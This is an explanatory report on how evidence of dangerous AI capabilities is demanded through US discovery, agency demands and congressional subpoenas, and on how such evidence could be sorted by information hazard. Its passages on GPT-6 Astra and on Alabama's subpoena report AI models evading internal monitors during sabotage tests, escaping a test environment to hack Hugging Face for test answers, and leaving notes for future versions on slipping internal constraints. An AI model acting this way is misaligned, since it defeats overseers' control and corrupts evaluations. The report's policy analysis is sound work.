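# Disclosing evidence of dangerous AI capabilities to courts and regulators

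## What capability evidence is and how showing it can do harm

Capability evidence is anything that shows what serious harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause. It can include test results from a model that broke into computer networks, transcripts in which a model helped with a step toward a biological weapon, or access to the model itself. The developer usually holds this evidence, though sometimes a government agency does. Courts, investigators and regulators can compel developers to hand over records of what their models can do, and litigants and members of the public may also request evidence. A document detailed enough to prove to a judge that a model is dangerous may also be detailed enough to help a criminal cause the harm.

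In a hypothetical case, attackers break into a hospital's network, lock its patient records and demand a ransom. For nine days the hospital turns ambulances away, and some patients come to harm. Investigators find that the attackers used a commercial AI model to discover an unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access software and to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The hospital sues the model's developer for negligence. To win, it must show, among other things, that the developer knew or should have known that its model could do this. The developer tested the model before release and kept the results, which the hospital has never seen.

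### Frontier models and the tests for danger

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The weights carry a risk unlike that of any ordinary document, because anyone who copies them has the model and can run it on their own machines and train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

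A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Both developers and outsiders run these tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyberattack, chemistry and biology. In a typical cyber evaluation, testers place the model in an isolated computer environment, give it tools and a target, and record how far it gets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the outside evaluator Irregular, gives overall scores for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. On tasks that used real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier. These percentages can show a court that the ability grew while revealing almost nothing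 to an attacker.

A score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra software tools or further training. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside parties who added such tools drew more hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests had measured. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities developed from a conference of more than 100 participants, concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. So if the developer in the hospital case answers that its tests found nothing alarming, the hospital will want to know what the testers did. But *The Singapore Consensus* also notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share". A method the hospital uses to show that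 the developer's test was weak could also help someone else draw dangerous capabilities out of the model.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people do the same task with the model and with only, say, an internet connection. The developer will probably strongly dispute uplift, because the model's part in the harm is smaller if the attackers could have broken into the hospital anyway. Good evidence is scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe early uplift studies on biological weapons that found little or no effect, but these had small samples and used models that soon went out of date. A more recent study they describe found substantial help on stand-in tasks. For cyberattacks, there is an anecdote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Engineers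 at the AI developer Anthropic with no formal security training had that model look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This suggests uplift, but there was no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

The same account shows how quickly a developer's knowledge can go out of date. Anthropic's previous model had turned a set of known browser flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. A month earlier the company had written, accurately as far as it knew, that its best model was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The date on a test report may therefore matter to the hospital as much as the score.

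Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from system cards (or model cards), the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. These can be frank. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put the model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability and acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Such a dated public admission would help the hospital a good deal, but it gives only conclusions. The hospital needs the underlying records to learn whether the developer saw the model carry out the sort of attack that hit its own network.

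### Why the law wants the records, and how it gets them

Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this information never leaves the company. Bengio and colleagues add that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. Without disclosure, the hospital could lose simply because the developer held the proof, which would hardly be fair. Disclosure also makes findings more accurate, which can help either side. The full record might show that the developer tested for exactly this kind of attack, saw the model fail to carry it out, and released it in good faith. Oversight depends on disclosure too. Bengio and colleagues observe that competition can push companies to cut back on safety work to release faster, and officials who must decide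 whether a powerful firm has done so need better evidence than the firm's own word.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must show the other relevant material. Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a guide for practitioners, describes comprehensive discovery as a hallmark of the US system. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the procedure for federal civil cases. The hospital's lawyers send the developer a written request for evaluation reports and transcripts. The developer produces them or objects, and if the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense, free of any privilege (such as the one for confidential talks between lawyer and client) and proportional to the needs of the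 case, even if a jury could not hear it as evidence. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how far the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor strongly favors the hospital. The list does not name danger to people outside the lawsuit, so a developer that fears a leak must present that danger as a kind of burden, or ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

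Regulators collect evidence differently. A statute may let an agency demand regular reports from a company, inspect it, or send it a subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testimony). Agency staff read what they receive, ask for more, and use it to decide whether to bring a case or change a rule. None of this requires a lawsuit or an injured party. In the invented case, a regulator that routinely collected evaluation results might have had the decisive report months before anyone attacked the hospital. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have recently set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes for AI, but they think it is too early to tell how useful these will be.

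Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a member of the public can make a public-records request to a federal agency, generally without giving a reason. The states have similar laws. The agency releases what it finds, except records covered by exemptions such as those for classified material and confidential business information. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can sue. A private developer does not have to answer such requests. But once it sends a report to a regulator, the regulator's copy is normally an agency record, and the hospital, a journalist, a rival company or a criminal can ask for it. The agency has no practical way to release a document to one member of the public and keep it from the rest.

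### Information hazards

The usual term for the danger of showing capability evidence is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information must be true, a transcript that describes a nonexistent flaw and an exploit that does nothing is not hazardous in this sense, however alarming it looks.

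Bostrom also distinguishes hazards by the form in which information is conveyed, and the hospital's lawsuit could produce several of them. A transcript with the exact commands that defeated the remote-access software is a data hazard, because a reader could use them directly. A memo that mentions only which component the model attacked, and roughly how, is an idea hazard, because a skilled reader could work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even if every fact is already public, because attackers have many avenues to choose from and benefit from learning which one is worth their time. They could learn this from a conspicuous courtroom fight over one exhibit, and Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire.

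Information hazards already restrict what scientists can study and publish. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test how far AI helps with weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The legal risk is greatest for realistic uplift studies, so researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on the use of AI by states. Bengio and colleagues say these limits create an evidence gap that adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk from AI. A court that asks for direct proof that a model helps people make weapons may find that no one has lawfully produced any. Cyber evaluations produce more direct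 evidence because testers can attack real software inside a sealed environment, but the records of those tests are also more dangerous to disclose.

The best proof in the hospital's case need not be dangerous to disclose. Suppose its lawyers find an email in which a manager at the developer calls the model frighteningly good at hacking. They could read it aloud in open court without endangering anyone. But the developer will reply that the manager was exaggerating, or that the test used a version of the model that ordinary customers could not get. The second reply has some basis in how companies test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its published results reflected a restricted form of access for security work, not the default product. To answer that objection, the hospital needs the full transcript, showing which version of the model ran, which safeguards were on, what the target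 was, and each step from the first prompt to control of the network. A jury could compare those steps with the attack on the hospital, but a criminal could also use them to attack another hospital that runs the same software.

In a similar case outside the courts, OpenAI was testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws when the model found and used two previously unknown ones. The company was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it announced the results. During that time, the test record was good evidence of Astra's ability and presumably also a working guide to breaking software that people were using.

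Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale with Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, because the software's maintainers had not yet fixed them, and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of the documents they withheld. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that it has not changed. This proves that the document existed, but not that the flaw was real or serious. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A lawsuit can easily last longer than that, so some flaws will become less dangerous before trial as users receive the fixes. Elicitation methods and model weights are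 likely to stay dangerous for longer.

### Trade secrets and dangers to outsiders

Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover ordinary commercial secrets. His catalogue includes the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's know-how and weaken its position. Courts have long dealt with this kind of risk. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the secret gets out, the owner bears most of the loss. The owner is also in court with a lawyer, can try to put a price on the damage, and may decide that winning or settling the case is worth giving up the secret.

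In the narrower sense that matters for capability evidence, an information hazard threatens people who are not in court. In the invented case, these are the patients of other hospitals, who have no lawyer there and probably do not know that the lawsuit exists. Neither party can be relied on to protect them. The hospital wants to win and would suffer little of the harm from a leak. The developer may cite the patients' safety when it is really worried about embarrassment, and Bostrom himself cautions that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

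An item can be both a trade secret and a hazard, as the weights of a frontier model usually are, but many items are only one of these. The amount a developer paid for a training run may be a valuable secret but wouldn't help an attacker, while a flaw in another company's remote-access software may have no commercial value to the developer but be very dangerous to publish. An order that keeps a competitor's staff from seeing a document protects trade secrets reasonably well, but it does much less to stop a thief who gets into an expert witness's email. The developer can also waive its trade secret protection and hand over the transcript, but it can't consent to the risk on behalf of the other hospitals.

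## Who can demand the evidence, and on what terms

In the United States, a party to a lawsuit, a criminal defendant, a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission or a committee of Congress may be able to demand evidence of dangerous AI capabilities. Each must meet a different legal test, and none depends directly on how much harm a leak would do. The company or agency that has the evidence must raise that danger through another objection, such as burden or trade secrecy.

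### Lawsuits between private parties

The hospital would start with Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which one party to a federal lawsuit can ask another for documents, electronic data and physical objects. The request must describe the items with reasonable particularity. It can cover anything in the developer's "possession, custody, or control", which usually includes test records that a contractor stores for it. The developer generally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything. Rule 34 also lets the hospital "test, or sample" what the developer produces. The hospital's lawyers could argue that this entitles them to run prompts on the model, although the rule was not written with AI in mind.

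Rule 26's relevance requirement can keep some of the most dangerous material out of a case without any argument about its danger. The hospital's claim concerns a break-in through remote-access software. A transcript in which the model attacked similar software is clearly relevant, but the developer's biological-weapons tests probably are not, and the developer can object to producing them on that ground alone. The rule's proportionality requirement may also protect the model's weights, because a full copy would be expensive to guard and would probably prove little beyond what transcripts and a supervised test of the model could show.

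If an outside firm ran the tests, the hospital can subpoena that firm under Rule 45, which gives people outside the lawsuit more protection. The hospital's lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening the firm. The firm can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then need not produce anything until a judge orders it to. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that calls for privileged material or imposes an undue burden. If the subpoena calls for trade secrets, the judge may cancel or narrow it, or may order production if the hospital shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship and ensures that the firm is reasonably compensated.

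Judges already order AI developers to hand over internal records in business disputes. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) describes an October order requiring OpenAI to give Apple more details about its employees' use of devices and tools, and about its recruitment practices. Those records would not help anyone carry out an attack, so the order offers little guidance on how a judge would handle a transcript of a working exploit.

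### Criminal defendants

Suppose prosecutors charge one of the attackers, who replies that the model picked the hospital as a target on its own. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material under *Brady* if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also requires the government, on request, to let the defendant inspect documents and objects it holds, whether or not they favor the defense, if they are material to preparing the defense or if the government plans to use them in its main case at trial.

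These duties apply to the government and generally cover only material that prosecutors and the investigators working with them hold. If the developer gave the FBI ten transcripts, the defendant may be able to see those ten. To get the thousands that stayed with the developer, he would need a subpoena under Criminal Rule 17. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), he would have to show that the material is relevant and admissible and that his request is specific. This test is much harder to meet than the one in the hospital's civil suit, where a broad request for relevant records is often enough.

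The danger of disclosing evidence is a weaker reason to withhold it once a defendant has shown that he needs it. Rule 16 lets a judge deny, restrict or postpone disclosure for good cause, but the judge cannot use it to override the defendant's rights under *Brady*, because those rights come from the Constitution. If the government cannot find a safe way to disclose evidence that the defense must have, it may have to drop the charge.

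### State attorneys general and the FTC

Consumer-protection laws commonly let a state attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit, to find out whether a company has deceived or mistreated its customers. The attorney general may need very little evidence to do so. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled for the state's Department of Law against a dealership that had refused to comply with a subpoena about its pricing. Investigators had a complaint and the findings of a colleague who had posed as a customer. According to Mondaq's *Alaska Can Ask Ya for Documents*, the investigation began with one anonymous letter, which the court considered enough to justify the subpoena.

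States also investigate together. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Its subjects include advertising, health data, minors, "deep learning models" and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user), according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The entry on models could cover evidence of dangerous capabilities, though most of the list concerns harm to ordinary users. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

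The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally. When it suspects a particular company, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to supply information for a market study. It used that power in 2024 to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies about AI partnerships. In 2025 it used the same power on chatbot makers (Insurance Journal, 2025). The courts' test for agency demands, from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), is easy to meet. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

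If a company refuses an FTC demand for documents, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. Andrew Ferguson, as the FTC's chairman, complained that this is slow and expensive, and warned that he would sue without waiting for the documents if he already had enough evidence (MLex, *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*). A developer that delays to protect hazardous material may therefore end up in a lawsuit, where it will face discovery anyway.

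OpenAI received a civil investigative demand from the FTC in 2023. The investigation was supposed to be confidential, but The Washington Post published a leaked, redacted copy of the demand that July. *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the FTC's questions. The agency asked about complaints of "safety challenges", which included weapons proliferation and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and about prompt-injection attacks, in which someone tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Full answers could easily have contained capability evidence. The leak exposed the FTC's questions but not OpenAI's answers, and ArentFox Schiff considered it extraordinary given the agency's record of keeping such investigations secret. Still, anyone holding such evidence would be unwise to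 rely on that record alone when deciding what to send.

Section 21 of the FTC Act gives some protection to a company that complies with an FTC demand. Material that the agency obtains by compulsion in a law-enforcement investigation is exempt from release under FOIA. The same section allows the FTC to give confidential material to Congress, but the agency must notify the company that supplied it.

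### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony on subjects within its authority. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that this power comes with the power to make laws, and in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not use it to expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A committee considering a bill on AI and cyberattacks would easily meet this test. Committees often begin with an invitation, which carries no legal duty to attend. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear after the company disclosed an AI-led spying campaign.

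A protective order from the hospital's lawsuit would not give the developer grounds to refuse such a committee's subpoena for its records. The order binds the people who receive documents through the lawsuit, but it does not normally restrict what the developer does with its own copies.

The committee might instead subpoena the hospital's lawyers, who hold copies under the order. The judge could punish the lawyers for breaking the order but has very little power over the committee, which is not a party to the lawsuit and never agreed to the order's terms. The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution limits the judge's power by protecting members of Congress from having to answer in court for their legislative work. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the clause barred a suit to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena. Courts have occasionally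 reviewed a committee's subpoena when a private firm held the papers, as in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), but the special limits the Supreme Court set in that case concerned a president's personal information.

A court can do little about what a member of Congress reveals in the course of official business. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its public record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Speech or Debate Clause protected him for this, but not for his arrangement with a private publisher. A developer that fears a similar disclosure has to bargain with the committee. Members might agree to read the transcripts in a closed room or to send a few staff members to the developer's office, but they can also insist on copies.

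### No privilege for dangerous information

A privilege lets its holder refuse to disclose evidence, even if the evidence is relevant and the other side needs it. US law has no general privilege for information that would help someone do harm. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts develop privileges case by case, unless the Constitution, a statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. If the hospital sues for negligence under state law, that state's privileges will usually apply. Federal courts have been cautious about adding new privileges. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create one for universities' confidential reviews of their professors. The Court also noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege.

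A developer could still ask a court to recognize a privilege for hazardous test records. It might cite *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court protected conversations between psychotherapists and patients, partly because patients would say less if they expected disclosure. Developers might likewise test less thoroughly, or write less down, if plaintiffs could use the results against them. That is a real drawback of disclosure, but under such a privilege, the more dangerous a company's model was, the less a court could learn about it. The company would also be the first to decide which records were hazardous, and it has an obvious interest in withholding them. Courts can already limit who sees a transcript, so they have little reason to let a developer withhold it altogether.

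The holder must therefore rely on ordinary grounds for objecting. It can argue that a request is irrelevant, too vague or out of proportion to the needs of the case, or that the cost of guarding the material makes producing it an undue burden. In federal civil cases it can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which lets a judge protect "a party or person" from harms including undue burden. A judge could read "person" to include the patients of other hospitals. The holder can also show that an item is a trade secret, which may lead the judge to restrict access even if it does not prevent disclosure.

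Some true privileges will cover part of the material. The attorney-client privilege protects the developer's confidential requests for legal advice, and the work-product rule generally protects what it prepares for a lawsuit. But a test that engineers ran before release, for their own purposes, does not become privileged because someone later emailed the results to a lawyer. The state secrets privilege could protect a transcript whose disclosure would damage national security, but only the federal government can claim it, so the developer would first have to persuade officials to step in. Separate laws restrict information such as classified records and nuclear-weapons design data. These could matter for some weapons tests, but they will not cover most transcripts of a model breaking into commercial software.

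All of these arguments are less likely to succeed before Congress. Committees have traditionally claimed the right to decide whether to accept court-made privileges, although *Mazars* suggests that witnesses keep at least the attorney-client privilege.

### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

Gold's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's models escaped the lab environment during a July 2026 test of their cybersecurity abilities and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data sets, to get the answer to the test. OpenAI realized its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*.

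On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on August 24 that it had subpoenaed the company. The subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), is dated August 20. It contains 16 requests and gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on September 14 to comply.

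Several of the requests are broad enough to cover very hazardous material. Request 2 is for all documents "relating to" the intrusion or the testing that led to it, which the subpoena defines as relevant in any way. That includes the step-by-step record of the attack. The Next Web notes that the states' letter, citing Hugging Face's interim report, counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions". An investigator could use the record of those actions to see exactly what went wrong, but a criminal could also use it to learn how to chain the same steps together against someone else, at least where the weaknesses remain.

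Request 7 is for all materials relating to the unreleased model that took part. Alabama did not define "materials", but its definition of "document" covers any record in any tangible medium. Read literally, the request includes the model's weights. It's doubtful that Alabama wanted them, since a consumer-protection office has no obvious use for a frontier model's weights and probably nowhere safe to keep them. But the text makes no exception for weights, so OpenAI would be wise to get written confirmation that they are excluded.

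Request 13 concerns notes that a model apparently left for future versions of itself. Reuters had reported that they included instructions for how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes would be striking evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its models, but they might also describe weaknesses in its containment. Alabama also asked for every step that OpenAI took in response, so a thief who obtained the whole file could compare the notes with those steps and look for weaknesses that OpenAI had not fixed.

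Request 16 has the widest reach of the four. It covers all materials relating to any current or past evaluation that prompts OpenAI's models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", including any use of a hacking test called ExploitGym. It has no date limit and includes models with no connection to Hugging Face. A full response would probably include the prompts and tools OpenAI uses to elicit its models' capabilities, the solutions to its tests and a collection of working exploits. Request 10, by contrast, is for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm the intrusion caused. If Alabama had drafted request 16 in the same way, OpenAI could have answered with test reports and summaries.

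The production rules make it hard to leave out dangerous details. One reads "No portion of any Document shall be masked". Another lets OpenAI redact privileged passages if it lists each redaction and explains the basis for it. The sensible reading is that OpenAI may black out legal advice but not the commands in an exploit. Someone at OpenAI must also swear that the company has withheld nothing except for legal privilege, and an employee who quietly removed the commands for safety could not truthfully sign that statement.

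OpenAI must deliver the files on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive and supply any passwords the state needs to open them, but the rules do not require encryption. If test logs are in a proprietary database, OpenAI must preserve the database's functions and provide the keys and instructions needed to review it. These requirements are fairly normal for a fraud investigation, in which lawyers want to search many emails, but for hazardous transcripts they would create a portable, searchable copy outside OpenAI's control. The subpoena lets the state agree to a different format, so OpenAI could propose a safer arrangement without first going to court.

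Alabama did not promise confidentiality in the subpoena, and the statute that authorizes it has no rule on the subject (Counsel Stack, *Ala. Code § 8-19-9*, 2026). OpenAI would have to look for protection in two other plausible places in state law.

Under Counsel Stack's *Ala. Code § 12-21-3.1* (2026), law-enforcement investigative reports and related material are not public records in Alabama, but it is unclear whether this covers a civil consumer-protection investigation. In vLex's *Something Extra Publ'g, Inc. v. Mack*, a newspaper sued for records of a shooting by a sheriff's deputy, and the sheriffs relied on this statute. The Alabama Supreme Court agreed with them, but the majority opinion, as quoted by Alabama Daily News, stressed that the shooting "was the subject of a criminal investigation". The statute also lets parties in noncriminal cases ask a court for some investigative material,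 so another company's lawyers might try to get OpenAI's documents that way.

The state's open-records law is a better fit. *Ala. Code § 36-12-40* exempts records that bear on the security or safety of people, structures or infrastructure, if releasing them could reasonably be expected to harm public safety or welfare. It also exempts records whose disclosure would otherwise be "detrimental to the best interests of the public". A transcript of a working attack ought to qualify under either provision. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that Alabama's courts read exclusions from the law narrowly, and a judge could well order the release of OpenAI's less technical records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Open Records Request Instructions* (2024) limit requests to Alabama residents, which would not stop a resident from posting a document online. (They also advise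 requesters to avoid terms like "related to", advice that the office did not follow in its own subpoena.)

Alabama law probably lets the attorney general withhold the most dangerous records from the public, but it does not guarantee OpenAI that he will. The exemptions that allow this do not settle how the state must store the material or which officials may read it, and they do not clearly prevent the state from sharing it. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), thought Alabama was likely to pass OpenAI's responses to other states. Justia's *2006 Alabama Code* (2006), an older text of the consumer-protection act, expressly authorizes sharing with other agencies for only one of the practices it prohibits, but does not forbid sharing for the rest. Each state that received a copy would handle it under its own records law.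 OpenAI's safest course would have been to negotiate a written confidentiality agreement before sending anything hazardous.

OpenAI also had grounds to resist. The Next Web points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers or conduct directed at the state, which would help OpenAI argue that the requests go beyond a consumer-protection inquiry. The subpoena lists no penalty, and if OpenAI refuses "without lawful excuse", a term the statute does not define, the attorney general must ask a court to order compliance. OpenAI could argue that a demand for every exploit it has ever tested is unreasonable, but a refusal to provide any record of the intrusion would be harder to defend.

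The public does not know what OpenAI has produced. On September 16, two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, said the state had been in contact with the company and "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She did not specify which requests were outstanding or whether OpenAI had objected to them, and no court fight over the subpoena had become public by early December. Before the deadline, OpenAI had said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisors and would send a technical report to the relevant authorities.

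According to Knowles, before deciding on legal action, Robertson wanted to find out what had happened, why, and how OpenAI intended to fix it. These questions are much narrower than requests 7 and 16, and OpenAI could probably answer most of them without handing over model weights or a working exploit.

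## Sorting the material by what a leak would enable

A full answer to Alabama's request 16 would put test scores and working exploits in the same delivery. OpenAI would delay harmless scores by months if it treated everything as dangerous, and would put exploits on the same hard drive as the scores if it treated everything as ordinary paperwork. The holder therefore has to sort the material before arguing about any of it. The Federal Rules contain no scale of danger, but the holder can do much of the sorting by asking what someone could do with each item, who could do it, how long the danger would last, and whether anyone could undo a leak. A judge may later check the answers, so the holder should record its reasons as it sorts.

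The table gives a working order, from least to most hazardous in the usual case.

| Material | What a leak would enable | Who could use it | How long the danger lasts | What could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall findings and scores | Choosing which model to misuse | Anyone, but they would still need a method | Until newer models overtake the scores | Nothing, but the harm is usually slight |
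| Test designs and task sets | Training a model to pass the test | Mainly AI developers | Until testers replace the tasks | New tasks, which can take months to build |
| Model transcripts | Repeating the steps the model took | Novices if the commands are complete, experts if not | From days to decades, depending on the subject | A fix to the target, if one exists |
| Elicitation methods and safeguard weaknesses | Getting help that a model would otherwise refuse or fail to give | Anyone who can use the model | Until the developer closes the gap | Better safeguards, if the developer still controls the model |
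| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Breaking into systems that run the software | Skilled attackers, and others with AI help | Until users install a fix | A fix |
| Access to a model without safeguards | Getting any harmful help the model can give | Anyone with the login | Until the holder cuts off access | Cutting off access, though the thief keeps the answers |
| Weights | Running and retraining the model freely | Groups with enough computing hardware | Indefinitely, though the advantage shrinks | Nothing |

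### Scores, test designs and transcripts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown how much a holder can disclose at the safe end of this scale. On December 1, 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for models to attack). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A jury could learn from these numbers that the attack was reliable and getting cheaper. A criminal would learn which model to try but not which prompts to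 use, and would face safeguards in the public version that AISI had switched off.

AISI also published a technical report on the test. According to Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it describes the network's structure, its main protections and the models' goal, which was to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. The models devised new techniques using cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Naming those fields reveals little that an attacker could use, but a full list of commands could reveal much more, because the fictional company in the test ran real Windows software and a technique that worked there might work elsewhere.

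The same report explains a mistake in the range's router that let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Publishing this flaw helped readers judge the result and endangered nobody, because the router belonged to a fictional company. Other caveats are just as safe to disclose, and a court that heard only "12 out of 12" without them would get the wrong idea. For example, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection.

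Even quite detailed scores can be safe to disclose. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished an earlier 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the developer in the hospital case says its model "failed" a test, a step count would show whether it failed at the start or one step from the end. Results by difficulty are similarly helpful. Irregular found that success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on its easy challenges, but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

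Developers sometimes announce overall findings before they have finished testing. While Astra was still an upcoming model, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A company that makes such announcements will have trouble persuading a judge that a similar finding is too dangerous to show the other side's lawyers.

Leaking a test's design mostly makes the test less useful. Developers can train a model on the tasks, deliberately or not, which makes its score a weaker guide to its behavior elsewhere. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation resources secure partly to stop developers from gaming them. Replacing a test is also slow. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The leak would be a real loss to the public, but it wouldn't help anyone attack a hospital. Tasks built on real software are the exception, because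 their solutions may be working exploits. The holder should remove such solutions from the task set and sort them with the vulnerabilities.

Transcripts are the hardest items to place because they vary so much. One may contain only a polite refusal, while another may contain an exploit that still works. The record of Astra's expert-led tests could easily include such an exploit. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that, besides finding browser flaws, the model found unknown flaws in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, and built working exploits.

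The volume of text also makes sorting difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Even if much of that was the same text read repeatedly, no lawyer could read a dozen such runs line by line. The holder would have to sort them in bulk, perhaps by target and date, and have specialists check the runs most likely to contain something that could still be exploited.

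### Methods, flaws and the model itself

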